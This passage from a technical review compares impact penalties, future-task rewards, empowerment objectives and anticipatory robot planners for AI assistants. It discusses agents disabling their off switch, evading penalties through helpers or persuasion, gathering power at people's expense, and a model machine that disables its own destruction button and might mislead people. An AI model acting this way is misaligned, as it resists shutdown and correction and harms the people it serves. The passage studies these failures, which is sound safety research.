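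Turner and colleagues also tried a version of AUP without the absolute value, and it produced the same behaviour and scores. Results from these two worlds can't establish that penalising gains is harmless. In the 2019 study, AUP passed tests in five worlds. A version that penalised only losses passed four of them, including Options and Damage, and failed the one in which the agent could disable its off switch. The 2022 result is also hard to interpret because the formula, as printed, penalises gains and rewards losses, the reverse of Proposition 3.3. An agent rewarded for losing options should have had even more reason to wedge the crate, so the printed sign may be a mistake.

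The experiment tested whether the game's score agrees with ordinary judgements about side effects, and on the intended function it does. The experiment provides much less support for AUP as an approximate solution. Turner and colleagues did not report the score of an optimal prefix policy, so we can't tell how close AUP came to it. They tried only one correction time, known exactly, whereas Proposition 3.3 assumes a geometrically distributed one. They also reused most of AUP's settings from the earlier study, and they say that AUP was designed to pass these tests. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that small handmade worlds can encourage "safety by overfitting", meaning solutions that work only in the worlds built to test them.

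Nobody seems to have repeated or extended the test since 2022. Turner and colleagues suggested estimating the score in SafeLife, a family of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Some earlier evidence on AUP comes from those worlds but uses a different measure. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) measured how much an agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. They used a single auxiliary function, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

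The results varied by task. On one task, AUP caused 39% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty and earned 11% more reward. On another, it caused about three-quarters as many. On a third, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks, but on the task with randomly appearing cells it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. AUP can thus work well outside tiny worlds, but these results don't show how well its agents would do after a correction.

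### Objections to impact penalties

Many objections concern the baseline. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. A baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, the vase breaks there, so the robot may collect its reward and then put the vase back. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state.

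Unfortunately, the same change removes good reasons for undoing things. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the penalty includes future effects, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce the penalty. The solution of the delayed game handles both vases correctly if the prior includes reward functions that value them. This solution is based on the state the assistant is actually in, and the baseline has no effect.

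Another difficulty is that impact can be good, bad or neutral. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. If it discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because the penalty still treats oxygen and poison alike, and the plant eventually shuts down.

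The game makes this distinction through the prior, so the designer still has to specify values, which impact penalties were supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel argue that impact should still be easier to specify than value. People who disagree about whether a war is good can agree that it is a big change, and a designer who overestimates the impact of something usually just makes the machine less useful. This seems right for large changes, but it helps less with a vase or a misplaced credit card, which matter only because somebody cares about them.

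The weight of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. A designer could start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues object that the behaviour may jump straight from useless to harmful. In the two-goal example, the agent switches at λ = 1.2 from staying in the hub forever to locking itself in room A, and no value of λ makes the agent wait for a message and then act on it. In SafeLife, too high a weight made the agent stop moving. A designer who knew p could set the weight with the formula p/(1 − p), but only for the game's own penalty, since AUP measures something else.

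Looking one step ahead can miss delayed effects. In the 2019 off-switch test, the agent had two steps to disable the switch. An AUP agent that compared only the next step did disable it, because it could still have done so after one step of doing nothing. With staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty was 1 instead of 250. AUP passed the test when it used a model to predict what would happen several steps later. But in a chaotic world almost every action eventually changes almost everything, so an agent that predicts well may find the penalty for every action too high.

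Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from other models or simple checks, which avoids computing optimal values. They also adjust the penalty's weight after each observed failure, which keeps the long-run failure rate near a chosen target if the default action is safe enough. Nayebi extends AUP to worlds that the agent only partly observes, and includes it among the objectives that rank above the task reward. A more common safeguard, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is to keep a language model's behaviour close to that of the model it started from. This limits changes in the policy rather than changes in the world, and can also limit how useful the system becomes.

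On the website turntrout, Turner gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks, if the agents are less capable than humans. Turner has since become more doubtful about the framework behind such estimates. In a later note on the web version of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal that a trained system will pursue. If that is right, designers with a correct penalty would still have to train a system whose goals reflect it. The 2022 paper makes a similar concession and describes its contribution to the larger problem as very small.

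More capable agents may also find ways around the penalty. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so Naiff and Goel warn that the agent could build a second machine or persuade a person to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. A penalty on losses is harder to evade this way, because a helper does not restore the abilities the agent has lost. But an agent that gains enough power can cause a great deal of damage and still keep all its own options open, and the solution of the delayed game does not penalize gaining power.

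## Keeping options open at the human's expense

An agent can keep its options open by stopping people from using things up. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, a dish of sushi moves towards a diner, who will eat it when it reaches the end of the belt. Nobody can use the dish after that, so an agent trying to keep its options open has a reason to take it off the belt first. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) takes this example from an earlier paper and uses it to test a new method of preventing side effects. Turner and colleagues describe the method as roughly a special case of their Theorem 2.9, so the delayed game may have the same problem.

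### A reward for possible future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase now can't put flowers in it later. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two, where the second is unknown and starts in whatever state the first leaves behind.

Each possible future task i is to reach a goal state gᵢ, for a single reward of 1. If the shortest route from state s takes Nᵢ(s) steps, the optimal value V*ᵢ(s) of the task is γ to the power Nᵢ(s), or 0 if the agent can't get there. While it works on the current task, the agent also earns an auxiliary reward at each step:

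r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · V*ᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β sets how much future tasks count. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount rate γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that it ends now. In a state that always ends the task, that probability is 1.

The formula resembles the reward function R′ of Theorem 2.9, which also adds the average optimal value, weighted by the probability that the new goal arrives now, to the reward for the present. The match is only approximate, because a reward function in the game gives reward at every step, whereas a future task gives it once. The designer also writes the current task's reward by hand and tunes β. Krakovna and colleagues use the highest β at which the agent still completes its task.

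An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state, which is equivalent to having that return as the only possible future task. The method stops working when the current task requires an irreversible action. An agent that has broken an egg to make an omelette has already lost this reward, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. If the agent is instead rewarded for being able to do many possible future tasks, it loses far more reward by setting the fire than by breaking the egg.

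### A formal definition of interference

The baseline policy π′ describes what the agent does by default, such as nothing. Interference means departing from it for some purpose other than the current task. To check whether an auxiliary reward encourages this, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero in every state, so that the agent earns only r_aux. Let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total that policy π then earns. There is an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

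W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

Their smallest example has two states. Action a leads from x₀ to x₁, from which there is no way back, and action b keeps the agent in x₀. The baseline always chooses a. We can think of x₀ as the dish on the belt, x₁ as the empty dish, a as doing nothing and b as holding on to the sushi. The auxiliary rewards are

r_aux(x₀) = β(1 − γ) · (F(0) + γF(1))

r_aux(x₁) = β(1 − γ) · F(1)

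Both policies earn r_aux(x₀) at the start. From then on, the baseline earns r_aux(x₁) at every step and the agent that holds on keeps earning r_aux(x₀). Holding on is therefore better if F(0) + γF(1) is greater than F(1), which gives the condition

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With a discount rate of 0.9, the agent interferes if the future task that needs the sushi has a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. With a discount rate of 0.99, the threshold is about 1%. The threshold is low because holding on only delays the other task by a step, while letting go makes one task impossible.

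### Filtering out what would have been lost anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent credit only for future tasks that would still have been possible by default. Suppose the agent is in state s after some number of steps. The method runs the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps, which leads to a state s′. It then imagines a second agent that starts the future task from s′, and pays the reward only when both agents have reached the goal. The value of the task becomes

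V*ᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of the two optimal values. From step 1 onwards, the baseline in the example is in x₁, where the sushi is gone. Keeping the sushi therefore earns nothing on the task that needs it and γ instead of 1 on the other task, so the agent should let the sushi go whatever F is.

The general proof for deterministic worlds is just as short. An agent that follows the baseline is always in state s′, so it earns γ to the power Nᵢ(s′) on each task. Any other policy earns γ to the power of a maximum that is at least Nᵢ(s′), so it can't earn more, and there is no interference incentive. Unlike the baseline in Turner and colleagues' Proposition 3.3, this one can change behaviour, because it caps what the agent can gain.

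The proof fails when the world is random. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. But if the method simulates the baseline separately from what really happens, and the agent does nothing, the probability that the vase stays intact in both the baseline and reality is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Guarding the vase raises this to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere with the person.

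The two versions would have to share chance events, so that the vase breaks in both or in neither, and guarding it would gain nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining interference this way. In a simulator, a program can do this by reusing the same random seed, but they say it is unclear how to implement the idea elsewhere.

The filter also has a drawback in deterministic worlds. If a vase is about to fall by itself, the auxiliary reward gives the agent no reason to catch it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this, since they count harm as a side effect only if the agent caused it. They also leave open how to choose the baseline.

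### The restaurant and four other worlds

In the restaurant gridworld, the fastest route to the agent's goal leaves the sushi alone, and taking it off the belt requires a detour. In the Vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path. In the Box world, the agent has to push a box either into a corner or to the side, where other tasks can still use it. Two other worlds have two or three coins to collect and the same number of boxes, and an agent that hurries can get the boxes stuck against walls. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

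| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

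Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi from the diner in every episode, and with one it went straight to its goal. The baseline made no difference in the other four worlds, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. The agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did no better than an ordinary agent in the Box and coin worlds, because doing the task there makes a return impossible.

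The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. A neural network that estimates the value of any goal state could handle that world but was less reliable. The agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an ordinary agent. All five worlds are deterministic, so the experiments don't test the case in which the proof fails.

### The delayed game has the same incentive

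Turner and colleagues don't apply this definition of interference to their game, but we can infer from Theorem 2.9 that an assistant with a broad prior will interfere too. Take the two states above, with the diner as part of the environment. Suppose the human wants the sushi kept, for a reward of 1 per step in x₀, with probability f. Otherwise they want it eaten, for a reward of 1 per step in x₁. With a discount rate of 0.9, R′ is f + 9p in x₀ and (1 − f)(1 + 9p) in x₁. The assistant should therefore hold on to the sushi if

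f > 1/(2 + 9p)

If the human is certain to speak at the next step, the threshold is 1/11, the same as in Krakovna and colleagues' example. It is 15% if p is 0.5 and 41% if p is 0.05. If the two goals are equally likely, the assistant takes the sushi for every p above zero. A uniform prior over all states makes this even more likely, because intact sushi can be in many places.

This is the same behaviour as propping open the door to room B before it jams, which seemed an advantage of the game over AUP. Both actions preserve something that would otherwise be lost. They differ only in that somebody wants the sushi eaten, while nobody wants the door to jam, and the game can represent that difference only through the prior.

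Even if the assistant's prior includes the human's wish to eat the sushi, the assistant leaves it only if that wish is likely or strong enough to outweigh the wish to keep it. With p = 0.5 and wishes of equal strength, the assistant must be at least 85% sure that the human wants the sushi eaten. This threshold is lower when the wish to eat is stronger. If eating is worth ten times as much per step as keeping, the assistant leaves the sushi even when the two wishes are equally likely.

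If the prior is right and the diner is the human in the game, taking the sushi helps on average. With f = 0.3 and p = 0.5, taking it is worth 7.85, compared with 6.30 for doing nothing. A human who wants to eat loses about 1.6 by waiting, while one who wants the sushi kept gains 9. The diner might still object, and in practice would probably reach for the dish. An assistant in an ordinary assistance game could learn from that, but the delayed game excludes such evidence. Suppose 95% of people who want to eat reach for the dish, and 5% of those who want the sushi kept do. When the assistant sees the diner reach, f falls from 0.3 to about 0.02, and the assistant should leave the sushi whatever p is. The reply therefore works if the assistant can learn from what people do.

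If the sushi is somebody else's dinner, that person's loss counts only as far as the human cares about it, because the game contains only the human's reward function. Suppose the human probably doesn't care either way, but there is a 1% chance that they want the sushi. The assistant should then take it if it can do so without any loss of reward.

### Whose options count

The game measures the assistant's ability and not the human's because the human can change the world only through the assistant. The human can ask the assistant to do anything it is able to do, so the assistant's POWER can stand in for the human's. This substitution no longer works once the human can act too.

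Suppose the human is also in the hub of the two-goal example, both rooms are locked, and there is one key. The reward is 1 for each step in which either player is in the right room. The assistant can pick up the key before the human does, and p is 0.2.

| Who has the key | Assistant's POWER | Human's POWER | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1 | 0 | 5.79 |
| Human | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The human already knows which room is right and would walk straight in. But an assistant that plans as if it were playing the delayed game assumes the human's actions don't move anything. It expects 5.79 with the key and 0 without it, so it takes the key, and both players lose about 3.2.

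The assistant avoids this mistake in an assistance game where both players can move, provided it has a good model of the human. If it believes the human would pick the right room less than 64% of the time, it takes the key anyway.

Turner and colleagues themselves warn that in some environments an agent perhaps shouldn't maximise its own POWER. Inside the game, an assistant that collects keys, money and permissions while it waits doesn't harm the human, because the message always gets through and the assistant then uses what it collected for the human's goal. A real assistant that never receives the message, or doesn't obey it, still has the keys, money and permissions. The POWER term encourages the behaviour that would be most dangerous if the other assumptions were wrong.

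### Empowering the human

Some researchers avoid the problem by having the assistant protect the human's own ability to act. They mostly use a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The empowerment of a person in state s is the most information that their next T actions can carry about the state they end up in:

E(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)]

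Here A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The difference is large if the human could end up in many states and their actions determine which one. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the human can reach. In the key example, a human with the key can stay in the hub or enter either room, so their one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Without the key, it is 0.

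Unlike POWER, empowerment needs no prior over goals, but it counts options that nobody wants. Adding an empty third room raises the human's empowerment to 2 bits but leaves their POWER unchanged.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that maximised its own empowerment would also interfere. Penalising it for losing empowerment relative to a baseline would miss some side effects, since it could replace one option with another and keep its total empowerment the same. Maximising the diner's empowerment instead gives the assistant a reason to leave the sushi within the diner's reach.

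Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the human's empowerment to the assistant's reward with a weight c:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, but not the human's goal. Du and colleagues used a gridworld in which a simulated human is trapped by blocks that the assistant can move. They compared this assistant with one that infers the goal from the human's movements. The table shows how often the human reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps when they did.

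| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The human then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made further progress. Du and colleagues note that switching to the empowerment objective at that point would have solved the problem.

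In another test of the idea, 20 people shared control of a simulated lunar lander with an assistant that couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment was too slow to compute, so the researchers instead used the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulations. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this bonus and 17% without it. The assistant had learned to steady the lander. Participants found that it made parts of the task easier, but the increase in their sense of control was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

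In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the approach work in larger worlds. They measure the effect the human's current action actually has on the future, given how the human and the assistant behave, instead of the largest effect it could have. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this "effective empowerment", which neural networks estimate from experience.

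In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored higher with a simulated human than three alternatives did. In a cramped kitchen, for example, it scored 91, compared with 69 for random actions, 39 for an assistant that inferred the reward, and 5 for the method of Du and colleagues. In another kitchen, it learned to wait until the human had put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

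Myers and colleagues also present a theorem linking effective empowerment E to the human's average reward J:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

In this formula, β measures how closely the human's choices follow their goals, and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely in a certain sense, that the discount rate is close enough to 1, and that the human can eventually reach every state. Under these assumptions, high empowerment guarantees some reward, but increasing empowerment doesn't always increase reward.

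The last assumption has to mean that every state is reachable from every other, because the inequality fails in the hub with one-way doors. A human who chooses at random there has more than 1 bit of empowerment, since the choice determines where they spend the rest of the game. This human's β is close to zero and J is bounded, so the right-hand side is also close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irreversible choices that make waiting worthwhile in the delayed game.

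An empowerment objective can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Many valuable goals require giving up options. In the delayed game, the assistant stops preserving options once it knows the goal, but an assistant that only maximises empowerment never stops.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained it on human-written programs to continue each one only as far as another model could predict the text, so it stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. This is the same plan as making the pie crust and leaving the filling to Alice, though the model does not try to infer what the programmer wants.

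Of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The method uses predictability as a rough substitute for empowerment, so its success is better evidence that it stops at the right point than that it preserves options over a long period.

### Other people in the same room

Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a user while a bystander walks around the same grid. By the paper's definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over the episode is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant.

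They generated 400 small layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
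| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant ended up on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. The 96% comes from assistants that froze any bystander who came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that used the empowerment estimate had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the estimate already assumed that the bystander moves at random.

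The percentages are hard to interpret because these experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the reference. In another layout, the bystander starts behind a box in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander in the same position. Some of the rates could be quite different if the reference were an assistant that did nothing.

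Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the modified assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, it substantially reduced the user's reward. Adding the two people's empowerment also requires someone to decide how much each person counts.

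Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective for whole populations from a list of desirable properties. It starts with C(g, s), the discounted probability that a person in state s reaches goal g, given how people and the machine are likely to behave. A person's power in bits is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and an exponent ζ above 1, typically 2, gives a few reliable options more weight than many unreliable ones. In the key example, a human with the key can remain in the hub or enter either room after one step, so their power is log₂(1 + 0.81 + 0.81), or 1.39 bits. Without the key, their power is 0 bits. If the assistant has the key but has made a binding promise to open whichever door the human names, which takes one extra step, the human's power is 1.21 bits. The measure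 therefore gives an assistant with the key a reason to make the promise.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into a total that gives more weight to those who have least:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h(s))

Here the sum runs over people h, and ξ measures aversion to inequality. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. If ξ is 1, no gain for the user can make up for taking the bystander's only bit. If ξ is 2, even unlimited gains for three users with 1 bit each can't make up for that loss. The machine aims for a high total over time and tries to avoid uneven and uncertain outcomes. It favors higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure probably leaves out something important.

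The objective also takes human error into account. A machine that follows it should limit the choices it offers, since people make more mistakes with long menus, and should sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. In one worked case with a 10% error rate, the machine asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Delay keeps the person's options open, but if the machine never obeyed, the person couldn't reach the goal. This partly answers the objection about the couple who want a child.

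In a simple model with two buttons, the machine usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end the help it gives. Disabling the button is reasonable if the machine really is helping, but people most need that button when the machine's model is wrong, as with Carey's faulty robot. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach their goals, and that it might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. These are predictions from theory and toy models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

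Heitzig and Potham's machine does not estimate which goals people actually have, so it does not wait for those goals to be revealed, but it also preserves options that nobody will use. They suggest a compromise in which the machine weights each goal by its probability and updates the weights as it learns. Designers would then have to choose a prior, as they do in the delayed game.

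## Choosing the prior and computing a policy in realistic settings

To apply Theorem 2.9 to a real household or office, a designer needs a prior over reward functions and must compute the optimal value for each reward function in it to get the average. A short list of likely goals is quick to solve but omits others the human might have, while a prior that covers every possible goal may contain far more reward functions than any computer could solve one by one.

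### How the prior decides what counts as prepared

Some priors require no knowledge of people. One gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, like AUP's auxiliary functions. Another puts all the reward on one randomly chosen state, similar to the future tasks of Krakovna and colleagues. Robotics researchers instead list the tasks a household might ask for and give each one a probability.

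These choices can lead to opposite advice. Suppose an assistant has to wait for instructions in either the kitchen or the attic, and can't switch later. In one step, it can make tea or soup in the kitchen, or arrange some boxes in any of ten ways in the attic. In either place, it can also do nothing, and anything it makes or arranges is permanent. That gives three states for the kitchen and eleven for the attic. According to the task list, people want tea with probability 0.5, soup with probability 0.4 and the boxes stacked by size with probability 0.1. The table shows the POWER of each waiting place. The last two columns are for a designer who records only whether the assistant has arranged the boxes, not how.

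| Prior | Kitchen | Attic | Kitchen, boxes simplified | Attic, boxes simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random reward for each state | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All the reward in one random state | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Task list | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With independent random rewards, POWER is the expected best of n draws, or n/(n + 1). With a single random goal, it is the share of all states that the assistant can reach. Both uniform priors therefore favour the attic when there are ten arrangements and the kitchen when there is one, though nothing in the house has changed. A uniform prior depends on how finely the designer happened to describe each part of the world, so it is not neutral. If the task list is right, waiting in the attic loses 0.8 per step.

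The task list has the opposite weakness, since it gives no weight to anything its author forgot. A designer could mix the two, for example with a weight of 0.9 on the list and 0.1 on the random goal state. POWER is an average over the prior, so the kitchen would score 0.83 and the attic 0.17, and the assistant would still have a small reason to preserve things not on the list.

*Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that specifying how a machine should arrive at a good goal merely restates the problem of specifying a good goal. That seems too strong to me for the delayed game, where the human eventually states the goal and the prior only has to guide the assistant until then. But the designer still has to make judgements about what people want, as the attic example shows.

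### Robots that prepare before they have a task

Robotics researchers have worked on a similar problem, mostly without using assistance games. *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) considers a household robot that receives one task at a time, where each task starts with the house as the last one left it. If someone asks the robot to clear the dining table, the quickest plan may be to put the dirty plate on the desk. Putting the plate in the sink takes longer but makes it easier to wash the plate or use the desk later.

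Their planner chooses the end state s that completes the current task and minimises

cost(s₀ → s) + Σ P(i) · cᵢ(s)

The first term is the cost of getting from the present state s₀ to s. The sum runs over the tasks that might come next, where P(i) is the probability of task i and cᵢ(s) is the lowest cost of completing it from s. Dhakal and colleagues call this sum the anticipatory cost. A robot with no current task can prepare by looking for the state with the lowest anticipatory cost.

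If the value of a goal is the negative of the cost of achieving it, the anticipatory cost is the negative of the average optimal value. Preparation is then a simplified version of waiting in the delayed game that leaves out the rewards during the wait, the time needed to reach the prepared state, and the date of the request. Under this rule, the Uber driver in the suburb would always set out for the city centre, however soon a booking was due.

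The robot's objective is more realistic than the game's in another respect. The game has only one final goal, whereas the anticipatory planner also counts the expected cost of the next task. It looks only one task ahead because planning for longer sequences would take too much computation.

Planning even one task ahead takes a lot of computation, since the planner has to solve every possible task from every end state it considers. Dhakal and colleagues moved this work to a training phase. They generated 250 block worlds, took 200 random states from each, and calculated the anticipatory cost of each state with an exact planner. They then trained a graph neural network to predict that cost from a graph of the world, in which the nodes are objects and places and the edges link each object to the place that contains it. When the robot receives a task, it first finds the lowest-cost plan. It then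 considers other places to leave the objects that the plan moves, and uses the network to compare the resulting states.

The researchers wrote 20 to 25 possible tasks by hand for each test world and made them equally likely. Over 32,000 tasks, an ordinary planner had an average cost of 827.8 per task. Anticipation reduced this to 785.1 (5%), and anticipation after a period of preparation reduced it to 735.9 (11%). The anticipatory planner also left the world in better order as it worked, so by the tenth task it did nearly as well as the one that had prepared. These figures don't include the cost of the preparation.

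### Larger homes and continuous space

*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extends the method to simulated homes with up to 14 rooms and to restaurants. There are far too many possible plans to list, so the planner adds extra conditions to the task and solves the modified versions. For a request to serve water, it might generate a plan that also leaves a jar clean and full, and choose it if the estimated future saving is large enough.

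*Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) added exact object positions. A planner that records only which objects are in a cabinet represents every arrangement of them the same way, even though mugs in front of the bowls make the bowls harder to get out. The system generates many solutions with a randomized planner and picks the one with the lowest immediate plus predicted future cost. Dhakal and colleagues tested it on loading a cabinet and on reaching objects past movable obstacles, and demonstrated it on a real robot.

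The table gives the reduction in average cost per task compared with a planner that ignores the future.

| Setting | Anticipation only | Preparation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block worlds | 5.2% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Homes | 5.4% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Restaurants | 31.5% | 36.1% | 42.5% |
| Movable obstacles | 32.7% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Cabinet | 16.7% | – | 22.3% |

In the homes, nearly all the saving came from preparation. Because the objects started in random places, much of this preparation was ordinary tidying, and the saving would probably be smaller in a home where people already keep things in sensible places. Anticipation during tasks helped more in restaurants, where tasks such as washing and serving depend on each other. With the movable obstacles, the robot prepared by arranging the objects roughly in a ring. It could then reach all of them without moving any, so anticipation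 during tasks gave no further saving.

Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has access to the distribution of tasks and that the test tasks come from the same distribution. The results therefore show the value of preparing with a correct prior. They also provide little evidence about irreversible actions, because the robot can usually put an object back or wash a dish. A poor choice creates extra work for the robot, whereas in the two-goal example it loses all the later reward.

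### Other robots and a person who reacts

A robot that prepares only for its own tasks can hinder other robots. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulates a restaurant shared by a cook, a server and a cleaner. Only the cleaner can wash dishes, so if it leaves a dirty bowl on the counter, the others must later interrupt it for help. The courteous planner adds up the anticipatory costs of all the robots, using a separate network for each. It reduced total cost by 20.5% compared with a planner that ignores the future and by 6.7% compared with robots that anticipate only their own tasks.

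This study also compared the learned estimator with exact calculation of the same anticipatory costs. Planning with the estimator was about seven times faster. The resulting plans were equally good when asking for help had no cost or a fairly low one, but their cost was about 4% higher when asking for help had a high cost.

When the cleaner had no tasks of its own and could spend up to 100 seconds preparing after every two tasks, the average time the cook and server took per task fell from 507 to 263 seconds. If this leaves out the cleaner's time, adding 50 seconds per task would still leave the total 38% lower.

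None of these planners models a human. Tasks arrive at random, and nobody reaches for a plate, gives a hint or puts back something the robot has moved. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) used a language model to simulate a user who could respond to the robot by accepting what it did, undoing it, or moving the object somewhere else. Earlier tests of such robots usually used fixed records of what people did without a robot.

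Two earlier methods scored above 0.6 on the fixed records, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the reacting user, their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. One method caused so much extra work that the user needed about 2.6 times as many actions as without a robot.

In Patel and Chernova's own method, a language model uses logs of the person's past actions to list goals, such as a cereal breakfast. A second network predicts which goal will come next and when it will start. These predictions substitute for the prior and the distribution of the revelation time, so a designer doesn't have to specify either. The method saved 17.7% of the reacting user's actions, and 30.8% for a simpler simulated user who followed a script. A robot that knew the future would have saved 44.4% and 51.3%, respectively.

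Between a quarter and a third of the robot's actions prepared for goals the user had not yet started, and these actions were correct less often than its help with current goals. The tests used three simulated households and no real users, so they are stronger evidence that fixed records overstate performance than that people would welcome this robot in their homes.

### AssistanceZero

*Is CIRL a promising agenda* also objects that inferring what a human wants becomes impractical as the environment gets larger and runs for longer. The best evidence against this is AssistanceZero, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues developed for their Minecraft game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human player sees the plan of the house the two players are building. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

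Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant on a collection of houses and tested it on others, rather than writing down a formula for the prior. The assistant is never told the goal and infers it gradually from the human's actions. Its belief can change at every step, so the simple reduction in Theorem 2.9 doesn't apply. The assistant can still prepare before it knows the whole goal. For example, once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

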